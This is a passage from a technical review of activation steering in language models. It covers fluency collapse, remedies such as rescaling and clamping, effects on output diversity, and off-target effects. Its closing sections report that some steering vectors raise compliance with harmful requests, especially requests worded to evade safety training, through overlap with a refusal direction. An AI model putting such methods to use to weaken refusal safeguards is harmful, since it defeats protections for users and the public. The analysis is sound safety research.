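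These averages may overstate the damage at a sensible strength. Bas and Novak tried values of α from 1 to 20, and both scores approached zero at the top of that range. They averaged over "all trials" without stating which strengths this includes. Their curves show that coherence and relevance fell as soon as α increased, while the target trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. The tolerable strength varied by behaviour. A few formatting behaviours benefited from strong steering, whereas imitations of public figures deteriorated at low strengths.

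In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested whether weak steering damages a model. They recorded Llama 3 8B's unsteered answers to questions on a range of topics, then measured how well the same model predicted those answers when steered at α = 1. Perplexity got worse on almost all topics. Hao and colleagues conclude that even weak steering harms the model, but the test only shows that steering changes the model's predictions. As they note, their measure approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered models. On average, no model predicts text sampled from another model better than that other model does, so a worse score was almost guaranteed, even if the steered model's own answers were different but equally good.

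In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with an SAE feature for the French language and measured the effect on a random sample of texts. Steering increased predictability most for a French text and reduced it most for a Dutch one. The perplexity of a steered model therefore depends on which text it has to predict, and an average over many texts can hide such differences. A test set with a lot of French would make this vector look beneficial.

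Most of these coherence scores come from language-model judges, which *Language Impairment as a Lens* gives a reason to distrust. It computes steering vectors as differences of means between transcripts of patients and healthy speakers telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. One vector targets Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and drops grammatical words, and another targets Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but carries little content. Two experts labelled the answers of seven steered models as healthy speech, a type of aphasia, or "model scrambles", which are failures no human speaker would produce, such as stray brackets and endless loops.

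The experts found 77 scrambles, and steering towards Broca's aphasia often caused them. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agreed with an expert on only 23 of the 77. A small classifier trained partly on examples of scrambles agreed on 51. The task was harder than rating fluency, because a judge can detect that something is wrong with a text and still mistake a scramble for aphasia. Still, the low agreement suggests that AI judges have trouble identifying mechanical breakdown. We can't infer much about ordinary steering from the number of scrambles, because these vectors were meant to produce impaired speech.

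### Why the text breaks

#### The activation gets longer and turns

Adding a vector αv to an activation h changes both the length and the direction of h, by amounts that depend on r, the length of αv divided by the length of h. The aphasia study reports steering strength as r and tests values from 0.1 to 4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. If v is at right angles to h, steering turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is r and multiplies its length by √(1 + r²).

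The updates from later layers do not grow with the activation, so they make up a smaller share of the sum as the activation gets longer. The last column of the table gives their weight relative to a run without steering.

| r | Turn | Length | Weight of later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 71% |
| 4 | 76° | 4.12 | 24% |

Much of the processing that fits the next word to the sentence happens in later layers, so weakening them could plausibly harm grammar. But we can't determine from the arithmetic how much of the damage at moderate steering strengths comes from the activation vector's extra length and how much from its change in direction.

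It does explain why α alone is a poor guide to the risk of harm. Hao and colleagues found that steering Llama 3 8B helped up to about α = 2, while the 70B version tolerated about α = 6. They suggest that larger models learn more robust representations. The larger model might also have had a smaller r at the same α. Hao and colleagues did not measure this ratio, and they list it among topics for future work.

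#### The activation leaves its natural range

The later layers are trained only on activations that occur on ordinary text, so they may handle other activations badly. Xu and colleagues inferred this from the shape of output curves. Hao and colleagues give the same explanation for gibberish at high steering strengths, but they do not measure how far the activations had moved.

Vogels and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they measure distance from natural activations. Of the three methods they compared, MERA produced the worst text. On a prompt from someone seeking amphetamines from a doctor, Gemma 2 2B steered with MERA began normally and then broke down into fragments such as "amphe", "for the" and "Here". They attribute the poor text to MERA's larger average α, which they think pushed the activations out of their natural range.

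Their figures don't fit this well. MERA's average α on this model was 0.27 for hallucination, 0.28 for short-sighted choices and 0.28 for refusal, but the perplexities were 6.1, 3.9 and 18.1 respectively. The text collapsed only on refusal, despite the similar α. In the ICML study, too, collapse depended on the behaviour and direction as well as the strength. The vectors may have had different lengths, though, so the same α may have moved the activations by different distances. A better test would compare the distance from natural activations with the quality of the resulting text for each prompt. Vogels and colleagues varied the permitted distance but reported only its effect on the target behaviour.

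#### The changes accumulate

CAA steers every token after the prompt, and an open-ended answer may contain hundreds. The model computes each new token using the shifted activations of earlier tokens and the words it has already written. In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, examples of a behaviour in the prompt have the same kind of effect as steering. Steered text already in the context might act as such examples, so that a constant α has a growing effect. A strange word can also lead the model to write more strange words. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 12-token answer derails 11% of the time and a 128-token answer 72% of the time.

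This would explain why vectors that do well on multiple-choice questions can fail in longer answers. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA corrected every wrong answer in a refusal test that required a single token, but only 1% in open-ended answers. The two tests used different prompts, so length may not be the only cause. The ICML study provides more direct evidence because steering only the early tokens reduced collapse.

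#### The vector contains more than the behaviour

A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, and in small sets some of these differences are accidental. Hao and colleagues found that as α moved away from zero, coherence fell significantly faster with vectors from a single pair than with vectors from many pairs. Bas and Novak similarly found that, for a vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at a low α, while those from larger sets kept improving at higher α.

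AxBench provides the strongest evidence that the choice of direction matters. ReFT-r1 and difference-of-means steering both add αv to the activation, but ReFT-r1 trains v both to make the desired answers likely and to detect the concept. Its average score was more than twice that of difference-of-means steering, so much of the latter's poor performance must come from its vectors rather than from adding a vector to the activation. Training does not guarantee a good vector, however, since another method in AxBench, which trained v only to make the desired answers likely, came last with a score of 0.026.

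These explanations are compatible. A vector with irrelevant components needs a larger α to change the behaviour by the same amount, and a larger α increases the activation's norm, moves the activation further from its natural range and creates a larger perturbation to accumulate.

### Remedies that keep the direction

#### Restoring the length

A simple correction scales the steered activation back to its original length:

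h ← ‖h‖ × (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

In the toy model, h = (1, 4) has a length of 4.1. Steering at α = 2 moves it to (7, 6), which has a length of 9.2. Rescaling it to its original length gives (3.1, 2.7), so updates from later layers have their normal influence again.

Rescaling does not undo the change in direction that steering causes. The next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same thing with or without rescaling. For the same reason, rescaling after the last layer has no effect, and at very large α the prompt still loses its influence. Rescaling should weaken the steering effect only modestly at first. At r = 1, the component along v is 71% of what plain addition would give, though the later layers also dilute it less.

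We should therefore expect rescaling to help when the vector is added at an early or middle layer and does damage by drowning out later layers. Wu et al., Hao et al. and Vogels et al. all added vectors without rescaling, so we can't tell from their results how much fluency it preserves.

#### Clamping

To clamp an SAE feature, Jørgensen and Hansen split the activation into its features, replace the coefficient z of the chosen feature with α, and put the activation back together, including the part that the SAE failed to capture. Everything else cancels, and the result is

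h ← h + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If the feature is already at α, nothing changes. If a prompt has pushed it above α, clamping lowers it. This answers the complaint in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that plain addition ignores what the context has already brought out.

There is little evidence that clamping alone makes SAE steering much better. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped 100 random features with the original labels, and their scores were largely consistent with those in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had added the feature directions instead. Scores improved when Jørgensen and Hansen changed how they selected and labelled the features.

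MERA is a form of clamping too, although Vogels and colleagues do not call it that. It chooses

α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖²)

where v·h, the dot product, measures how much of the vector's direction the activation already contains. After the addition, this quantity equals λ if it was below λ before, and otherwise MERA leaves the activation alone. The rule only helps if λ is a sensible target. Vogels and colleagues set it using a spam-detection task and then applied it to other behaviours, which may be why the text collapsed on refusal. Their results show what can happen when the target value comes from the wrong task, and a λ tuned for each behaviour might do much better.

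#### Staying within the natural range

Vogels and colleagues propose In-Distribution Steering, which chooses the largest α that keeps the activation among those the model produces when it shows the target behaviour naturally. They collect activations from prompts where this happens, then measure how far a new activation is from the average. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and so allows more movement in directions where the activations vary a lot. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations lie.

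In the toy model, the cheerful activations have their mean at (5, 2). Suppose their standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, and that the limit is 2. For h = (1, 4) and v = (3, 1), the rule requires

(1 + 3α − 5)² + ((4 + α − 2) / 2)² ≤ 2²

The largest α that keeps the activation within the limit is 1.62. For a prompt that is already cheerful, with activation (6, 1), the largest α is only 0.32. If no α brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

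It repeats this for each token and each suitable layer. A layer is suitable if the vector can distinguish positive from negative examples there with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of at least 0.7. Since the shift from one layer persists in the residual stream, later layers can add less to it. This spreads the total shift over several layers, each with its own limit.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on open-ended answers from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the models and three tasks. The effect is the share of answers that steering corrected, out of those that lacked the target behaviour. A negative effect means that steering made things worse overall, and its size is the share of good answers that steering spoiled.

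| Method | Steering effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |

In-Distribution Steering had a much larger effect than CAA, but its text was slightly less fluent by this measure, so it is better described as a way to steer harder without collapse than as a way to make CAA more fluent. Most of its advantage was on hallucination and short-sighted choices, where CAA at α = 1 had almost no effect. On refusal, where CAA already worked, its effect was nearly the same as CAA's (0.86 against 0.84) and its perplexity was higher (5.8 against 5.1).

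Vogels and colleagues tested CAA at only two fixed strengths, and tuning the strength for each behaviour would have made the comparison fairer. They also do not report perplexities for the unsteered models, so we cannot tell how much any of the methods reduced fluency.

The method does not guarantee natural activations either. To make the distances reliable, Vogels and colleagues reduce each activation to a few principal components that account for about 40% of the variance, so an activation can pass the check and still be far from normal in the directions the check ignores. The collected activations also come from the last token of each prompt, but the method applies the limit to tokens throughout the answer, where the natural range may differ.

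#### Steering fewer tokens

The simplest way to limit accumulation is to stop steering after the opening of the answer. In the ICML study, this reduced collapse and preserved the effect on the behaviour, which supports Panickssery and colleagues' suspicion about steering so many positions.

Steering mainly at the start of a response may work because the opening often determines what follows. Once a model starts agreeing to a request, it usually continues, so steering at full strength throughout adds little except the risk of collapse. This approach may work less well for behaviours that the model has to maintain word by word, such as writing in capitals, although the capitals already written would make more capitals likely. The study did not test this case, since its seven behaviours were all relevant to alignment.

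## Does steering make outputs less diverse?

Suppose we ask a model three questions, about boiling an egg, visiting Paris and filing a tax return, ten times each. Its output can vary within a single answer (sample-level diversity), across the ten answers to one question, or across the three questions (both set-level diversity). The two kinds of set-level diversity can change independently. For example, a steering vector for weddings might turn every answer into wedding advice, while the ten answers to each question still give ten different pieces of advice.

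According to the theory of steering strength, steering can make outputs either more or less diverse. Under very strong steering, a transformer's next-word probabilities no longer depend on the prompt, so answers to different questions should become alike. Mild steering can spread the probabilities more evenly, as in the four-token example, which would make repeated answers to one question more varied. Some similarity between answers to different questions is also intended, since steering toward a topic such as weddings is meant to make them all mention it.

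### Measuring variety

MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, scores a single text. A program reads the text word by word and tracks what share of the words so far are distinct. When this share falls below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program records the number of words read and starts a new count from the next word. The score is the average length of these stretches, so more varied wording gives a higher score. In "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug", the share first drops below 0.72 at the tenth word, when only seven of the ten words are distinct.

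Two other measures score a whole set of texts. The compression ratio is the size of the combined texts divided by their size after compression. Compression replaces repeated strings with short references, so similar texts shrink more and get a higher ratio. Researchers often invert the ratio so that a higher number means more diversity. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number of word sequences.

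Length distorts both set-level measures, because longer texts reuse more common words and phrases. In "the cat sat on the mat", 83% of the words are distinct, and in "and the dog sat on the rug", 86% are. When the two are joined, only eight of the 13 words are distinct, or 62%, although neither half has become more repetitive. Length affects MTLD less because it repeatedly restarts its count. But none of the three measures reflects whether a text makes sense, and word salad can score very well because random words seldom repeat.

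### Steering towards bad behaviour

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects diversity as part of their work on generating training data for classifiers that detect harmful output. These classifiers need examples of harmful output, which well-trained models rarely produce. Steering could supply the examples, but a classifier trained on near-identical texts may miss harmful output that looks different.

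They steered the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, towards four behaviours: contradicting a source document ("unfaithfulness"), toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. For each behaviour, they made four vectors from 128 pairs of examples: the difference of means, the same vector scaled to a length of 1, the weights of a logistic classifier, and the output of a recursive feature machine, an iterative method for finding directions that matter to a classifier. They added each vector at every layer, at ten strengths from α = 0.1 to α = 1. At each strength, the model wrote one answer of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts. The set-level results therefore measure variety across answers to different prompts, not across repeated answers to the same prompt.

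Deshpande and colleagues report each measure's correlation with steering strength (α), averaged over the four kinds of vector. Set-level diversity, measured by the inverted compression ratio, fell as strength increased in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the 7B model, where diversity rose (+0.73). MTLD also fell in seven combinations, but its correlations for unfaithfulness and toxicity were close to zero.

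Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering harms set-level diversity more than sample-level diversity. They compare this to the effect of post-training, which can make a model's answers more alike while each answer stays varied. But their correlations don't show which kind of diversity is harmed more. Each sample-level (MTLD) correlation uses 1,000 individual answers, whereas each set-level correlation uses ten scores, one for each set of 100 answers. Pooling answers reduces noise, which strengthens correlations. Suppose a score falls by one point at each of the ten strengths, while individual answers at the same strength have a standard deviation of 20. Strength and score then correlate at about −0.14 across the 1,000 answers, but at about −0.82 across the ten averages, although the decline is the same. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a drop, so a score that fell by only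 1% in total, in equal steps, would correlate with strength at −1.

Answer length also complicates the results. The 32B model's answers got longer as α increased, which by itself makes a set look less diverse. Deshpande and colleagues cut all answers to the set's median length before scoring them, but they acknowledge that this does not fully remove the bias. The 7B model's answers mostly got shorter, which should make them look more diverse. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the 7B model's drops in diversity, but it might explain part of the rise on sycophancy.

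The loss of variety within answers appears to depend on how strongly the vector steers the model. For hallucination on the 7B model, MTLD correlated with α at −0.77 with the plain difference of means, but at zero when the same vector was scaled to a length of 1. The plain vector was evidently longer, since it also raised hallucination much more consistently (0.77 against 0.14) and harmed coherence more (−0.90 against −0.46). Averages over the four kinds of vector therefore mix strong and mild steering.

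Their comparison of model sizes has the same problem, because the same α may steer one model more strongly than the other. They combined success, coherence and MTLD into one score and compared the 7B and 32B models on it for each behaviour and kind of vector. The 7B model scored significantly higher in eight of the 16 comparisons, and the 32B model in two.

### Is the steered text varied enough to be useful?

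For the practical test, they took real training data for each behaviour, kept the good examples, and replaced the bad ones with steered answers from the 7B model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to distinguish the two groups, then tested this classifier on real examples. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the original data and on answers the same model gave when prompted to misbehave.

Each score below is an AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random bad example as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each behaviour had 28 steered runs, using four kinds of vector at seven strengths each.

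| Behaviour | Original data | Prompted text | Best steered text | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Deshpande and colleagues report that steering beat prompting on three of the four behaviours. They compare the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run, so the lead of 0.002 on hallucination means little. The leads on sycophancy and unfaithfulness are larger. Overall, steering beat prompting in 29 of 112 runs.

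Another 24 runs steered only one layer, using the scaled vector for unfaithfulness, and 12 of them beat prompting, bringing the total to 41 of 136. Steering one layer was less reliable than steering all layers, which beat prompting in all seven runs listed in the paper's detailed results for the same behaviour and method. The best one-layer score was almost as high, at 0.692 against 0.697. The paper describes the one-layer result as slightly better, but it gives the all-layer result as 12 wins in 28 runs, which doesn't match its detailed results.

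Classifiers tended to perform worse when trained on text that showed the behaviour more strongly. The correlation between the success score and the classifier's performance was −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. Because the good examples were real and the bad ones were steered, a classifier could learn to recognise damaged text instead of the behaviour, which would not help it with real examples.

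Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength with the highest harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, but diversity adds little to this rule. On sycophancy, the harmonic mean of success and coherence correlated with classifier performance at 0.38, and adding a diversity measure changed this to between 0.35 and 0.43. On unfaithfulness, adding diversity raised the correlation from −0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.27, but coherence alone correlated at 0.60. With 28 runs per behaviour, differences this small could be due to chance. Diversity and coherence also usually fell together as α increased, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

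### When steering raises diversity

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (June 2026), Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They also used steering to produce training data, generating short texts for sentiment and topic classifiers in eleven languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. They steered two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 at a single layer.

The researchers made one kind of vector to represent a language by taking the average activation over text in that language and subtracting the average over text in the other ten. The other kind represented quality. To make it, they machine-translated human-written texts into another language and back, then subtracted the average activation of the results from that of the originals. They measured diversity by the share of three-character sequences that were distinct and by the average distance between the texts'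 embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning.

When the prompt contained no example texts, steering generally increased diversity, especially at early layers and in the smaller models. Gemma 2 27B was an exception. With examples, the results were mixed, even within one model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the language vectors at layer 7 raised character diversity by 43% and embedding diversity by 57%, while the quality vectors at layer 15 lowered them by 18% and 45%.

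Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **Type of vector.** Deshpande and colleagues pushed towards particular behaviours, while Cegin and colleagues pushed towards properties that texts on any subject can share. In terms of the reweighting formula, a vector for Amharic should favour a great many words, whereas a vector for toxicity may favour only a few.
- **Type of set.** Deshpande and colleagues compared answers to 100 different prompts, which vary from the start and lose variety if the prompt loses influence. Cegin and colleagues asked for dozens of texts with the same label. Without steering, such texts may be quite similar, so almost any disturbance could make them more varied.
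- **Strength.** Cegin and colleagues used α from 1 to 4 on Llama and from 25 to 100 on Gemma, and no common scale relates these to the OLMo values. They averaged diversity over all strengths, so an initial rise and a later fall would not show up.
- **Baseline.** Cegin and colleagues compared steered with unsteered text, whereas Deshpande and colleagues compared weak with strong steering. This probably matters less, since their weakest steering barely changed the text.

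The type of vector and the type of set seem the most likely reasons, but the studies differ in both, so their results cannot separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by sampling several answers to each prompt with each kind of vector.

Some of the added variety was probably noise. When Cegin and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to rate the texts, steering usually led to slightly lower scores for fluency, use of the right language and fit with the intended label. Language vectors at the early layer of Llama 3.1 70B lowered all three scores by about 10%. In the same model and layer, with examples in the prompt, character diversity fell by 30% while embedding diversity rose by 44%. Texts that repeat the same strings but have very different embeddings may be partly garbled.

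The steered texts were still useful for training classifiers. With quality vectors at early layers and no examples in the prompt, classifiers trained on steered text beat those trained on unsteered text in 43 of 44 combinations of model and language when the steering strength α was tuned for each combination. They did so in 35 of 44 when each model used a single α.

### Steering several answers apart

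Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every answer. A program that generates several answers to one prompt in parallel could instead use a different vector for each, chosen to make the answers diverge. This would help when someone samples many solutions and keeps the best, since extra samples don't help if they repeat the same mistake.

In *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues do this for mathematical problems. They measure how spread out the activations are by the volume they span, which for two activations is the area of a parallelogram. For example, (4, 1) and (4, 2) span an area of 4. Adding (0, −1) to the first and (0, 1) to the second gives (4, 0) and (4, 3), which span an area of 12. Their method searches for steering vectors of a fixed length that make the volume as large as possible. It counts the volume of every subset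 of the solutions, since otherwise it could push one solution far away and leave the rest clustered. It recomputes the vectors every 500 tokens. The steering itself is addition, and "Riemannian" refers to the search, because vectors of a fixed length form a sphere.

GPT-4.1 mini counted the distinct approaches among the solutions. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 6.83 approaches with steering and 3.60 without, at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens less often, which should steadily reduce variety. But the unsteered counts were 6.67 at a temperature of 1.0, 3.60 at 0.8, 3.37 at 0.6, 6.17 at 0.4 and 2.97 at 0.2. At 1.0 and 0.4, where the unsteered count was above 6, steering made almost no difference. On two larger benchmarks with 1,175 problems in total, it changed the count by at most 0.12 in either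 direction. The large gains on AIME24 therefore look more like an oddity of the unsteered runs than an effect of steering.

Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, add steering vectors to the outputs of the attention heads in one layer. They recompute the vectors at every token and keep them at right angles to one another. The length of the vectors depends on the activations of all the answers together. In the stronger of their two settings, with 20 nearly identical answers, each vector would be about three times as long as the activation it changes.

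In one experiment, models wrote 20 tests for a computer program and were scored on coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test ran. For Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1.0, steering raised coverage from 60% to 91%. Coverage with a single test also rose, from 57% to 82%, so most of the gain cannot come from diversity. Steering seems to have helped mainly by producing more usable tests, since the share with valid syntax rose from 18% to 72%. The other 19 tests added 9 percentage points of coverage with steering and 3 without it, which suggests that the tests also became somewhat more varied.

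In the other experiment, models generated scientific ideas, which GPT-4.1 mini scored from 0 to 10. Steering Qwen2.5-3B at a temperature of 0.2 raised the benchmark's "fluency" score, which here means the number and variety of ideas, from 2.68 to 5.09, while originality, feasibility and clarity hardly changed. This is better evidence that steering can increase variety without harming quality. But on this task, raising the temperature achieved most of the same gain more simply. At a temperature of 1.0, the model scored 5.42 without steering, with similar scores for quality, and steering raised this only to 5.81.

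### Where the claim of diversity collapse comes from

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* states that linear steering often causes diversity collapse, poor fluency and unstable off-target behaviour. It supports this with a single group of seven citations, to works by Wu, Da Silva, Bigelow, Tan, Hao, Bhalla and Pres, each with colleagues. Each work may not support all three claims, but at least one should have measured diversity.

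Most of the seven papers show no sign of having measured diversity. Wu and colleagues scored answers for concept, instruction-following and fluency. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of answers that fit a persona, and Hao and colleagues measured perplexity and coherence. None of these measures captures diversity, since a model that gave the same fluent, relevant sentence every time could do well on all of them. Deshpande and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They also discuss Wu and Da Silva, and describe diversity as absent from earlier work on steering. They do not mention Bhalla or Pres, so we can't infer from their statement whether those two measured diversity.

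The manifold paper's own experiments measure probabilities rather than the variety of generated texts, so they do not fill the gap. In one experiment, on a network that predicts video frames of a car, linear steering spread the probabilities more widely over the car's possible positions than curved steering did. In its discussion, the paper returns to the problems of linear steering and cites five of the seven works again. It names brittleness, incoherence and off-target effects, but not diversity.

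Deshpande and colleagues slightly overstate their novelty when they say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to evaluate steering with set-level measures. Ho Khanh and colleagues had already counted distinct approaches across steered solutions in work for the 2026 AAAI conference, although they were trying to increase variety. The claim is more plausible if it covers only the loss of variety as a side effect of steering towards a behaviour. If that narrower claim is true, the earlier works cited for diversity collapse could not have shown it across whole sets of outputs.

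## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

A steered model can write fluent, varied text and still behave in ways nobody intended. For example, a vector that makes it more agreeable may also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests. We should expect such off-target effects even if every concept in the model has its own direction.

### Why a vector affects more than its target

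Let g be some property of the output that we are not trying to change, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. It depends on the activation h at the layer where we add the vector. For a small shift,

change in g ≈ α (v · u)

where u is the gradient of g. It points in the direction in which a small step raises g fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The dot product v · u equals the length of v times the length of u times the cosine of the angle between them, so g stays the same only if v is at right angles to u.

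Suppose u has length 1 and αv has length 5. If the cosine between them is 0.2, g rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. At that cosine, the same shift would change g by only 0.08. A vector should therefore barely affect most unrelated properties, but even a cosine of 0.2 has about 13 times the effect of a random overlap.

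A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. Training may also give similar directions to related concepts, such as sycophancy and refusal, which both concern whether to go along with the user.

The formula gets less accurate as α grows. The gradient u can also differ between prompts, which is one reason the same vector affects some prompts more than others.

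Two steering vectors can have similar effects even when the cosine between them is low. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a CAA vector for sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The role vectors were not designed to affect sycophancy, although the researchers tuned their strength on sycophancy examples. The absolute cosine between the role vectors and the CAA vector was below 0.17, yet selected role vectors achieved 68–98% of the CAA vector's average reduction in sycophancy. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can have the same dot product with a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a dot product of 1 with u = (1, 1).

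Side effects can also come from the examples used to make the vector. If the polite examples are usually longer than the rude ones, the difference of means contains a component for length as well as one for politeness. Adding more examples of the same kind would not remove the length component. Braun made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Vectors only need similar dot products with the gradient of the target behaviour to steer it equally well. Their other components can differ, so they may have different side effects.

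### Which behaviours change most

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects on 18 datasets in nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy ("epistemic integrity"), moral and political views ("normative judgment"), and social behaviours. The last area covers sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation.

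They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. Three of their five methods add vectors: CAA, PCA (which uses a principal component) and LAT (which adds principal components at several layers). The other two, DIM and ACE, compute a difference of means but use it to remove or reset part of the activation. They searched for the best layer and strength for each method and rejected any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit.

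Siu and colleagues call the size of the side effects entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers the datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by +2, −2, 0 and −10 points, the entanglement is √(108/4), or 5.2 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight. Improvements and random noise also count towards entanglement, so a high value does not necessarily indicate harm.

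Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, whichever behaviour was steered. Their entanglement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. In individual cases, scores for social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

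The reasoning results are limited evidence that steering leaves reasoning intact. All three tests are multiple-choice, so they do not show whether the model can still reason through a long answer. One of them, GPQA, contains expert-level questions that models this small probably answer not far above chance, so steering could not lower their accuracy much.

No method was best for every model and target. Siu and colleagues divided the improvement on the target by the entanglement, so a higher ratio means a better trade-off and a negative one means the target behaviour got worse. When they used CAA to reduce bias, the ratio was 4.26 on Llama, −0.05 on Qwen and −0.41 on Gemma. ACE had the best ratios for suppressing refusal on all three models, but on Llama both CAA and PCA beat it at reducing hallucination. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, so results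 from one combination are a poor guide to another.

On Llama, CAA and PCA both improved accuracy by roughly 50% on a test for unsupported claims, but PCA reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt while CAA made them more common. The model, the target and the size of the gain were about the same, so the difference must come from how each method made and applied its vector. The dot-product formula predicts this for two vectors that overlap equally with the target but differently with another behaviour.

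Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition explains entanglement in general, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not identify the overlapping features. Superposition also does not explain why social behaviours changed more than reasoning did.

### Vectors that change refusal by accident

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the role of overlap more directly. They made CAA vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, then measured how often six steered models (3 to 32 billion parameters) complied with harmful requests.

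The steering vectors typically changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points on plainly worded requests. When the requests included simple wording designed to get around safety training, some vectors raised compliance by more than 30 points. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Steering towards openness or sycophancy generally made the models comply more, while steering towards coordination with other AIs made them comply less, an effect few people would guess from the trait's name.

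To explain these changes, Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and this direction was strongly correlated with the vector's effect on compliance (−0.92 to −0.95). In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, there was no relationship (0.15). The published correlation and p-value for that model imply that only about nine vectors were used, so the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain.

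A correlation could arise for other reasons, so they also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction:

v ← v − (v · r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1. This consistently reduced the effect on compliance, which is good evidence that the overlap causes at least part of it. Removing a small overlap also changes the vector very little. If v has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with r, the remaining vector has a length of 4.9. The correction may be incomplete, however, because other researchers have found that refusal depends on several directions.

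The same cosine with the refusal direction had a larger effect in larger Qwen models, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that these models are more sensitive to overlap with that direction. But longer vectors would produce the same result, because the dot product increases with vector length even when the cosine stays the same.

Safety can also change when steering takes place only during training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which an automated pipeline produces from a description of a trait. These vectors can be used for preventative steering. For example, a developer fine-tuning a model on data that might teach it to hallucinate adds the hallucination vector during training, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights, and removes the vector before using the model. Chen and a co-author recommended this approach partly because it preserved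 scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined how preventative steering affects refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination, varying the amount of steering. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
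|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, so neither measure would have revealed the shift in safety. Hallucination fell much less than compliance did, and its score was still at least 70% on every model. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that the vector mostly counteracted this. If so, we can't conclude that a hallucination vector would make an ordinary model safer.

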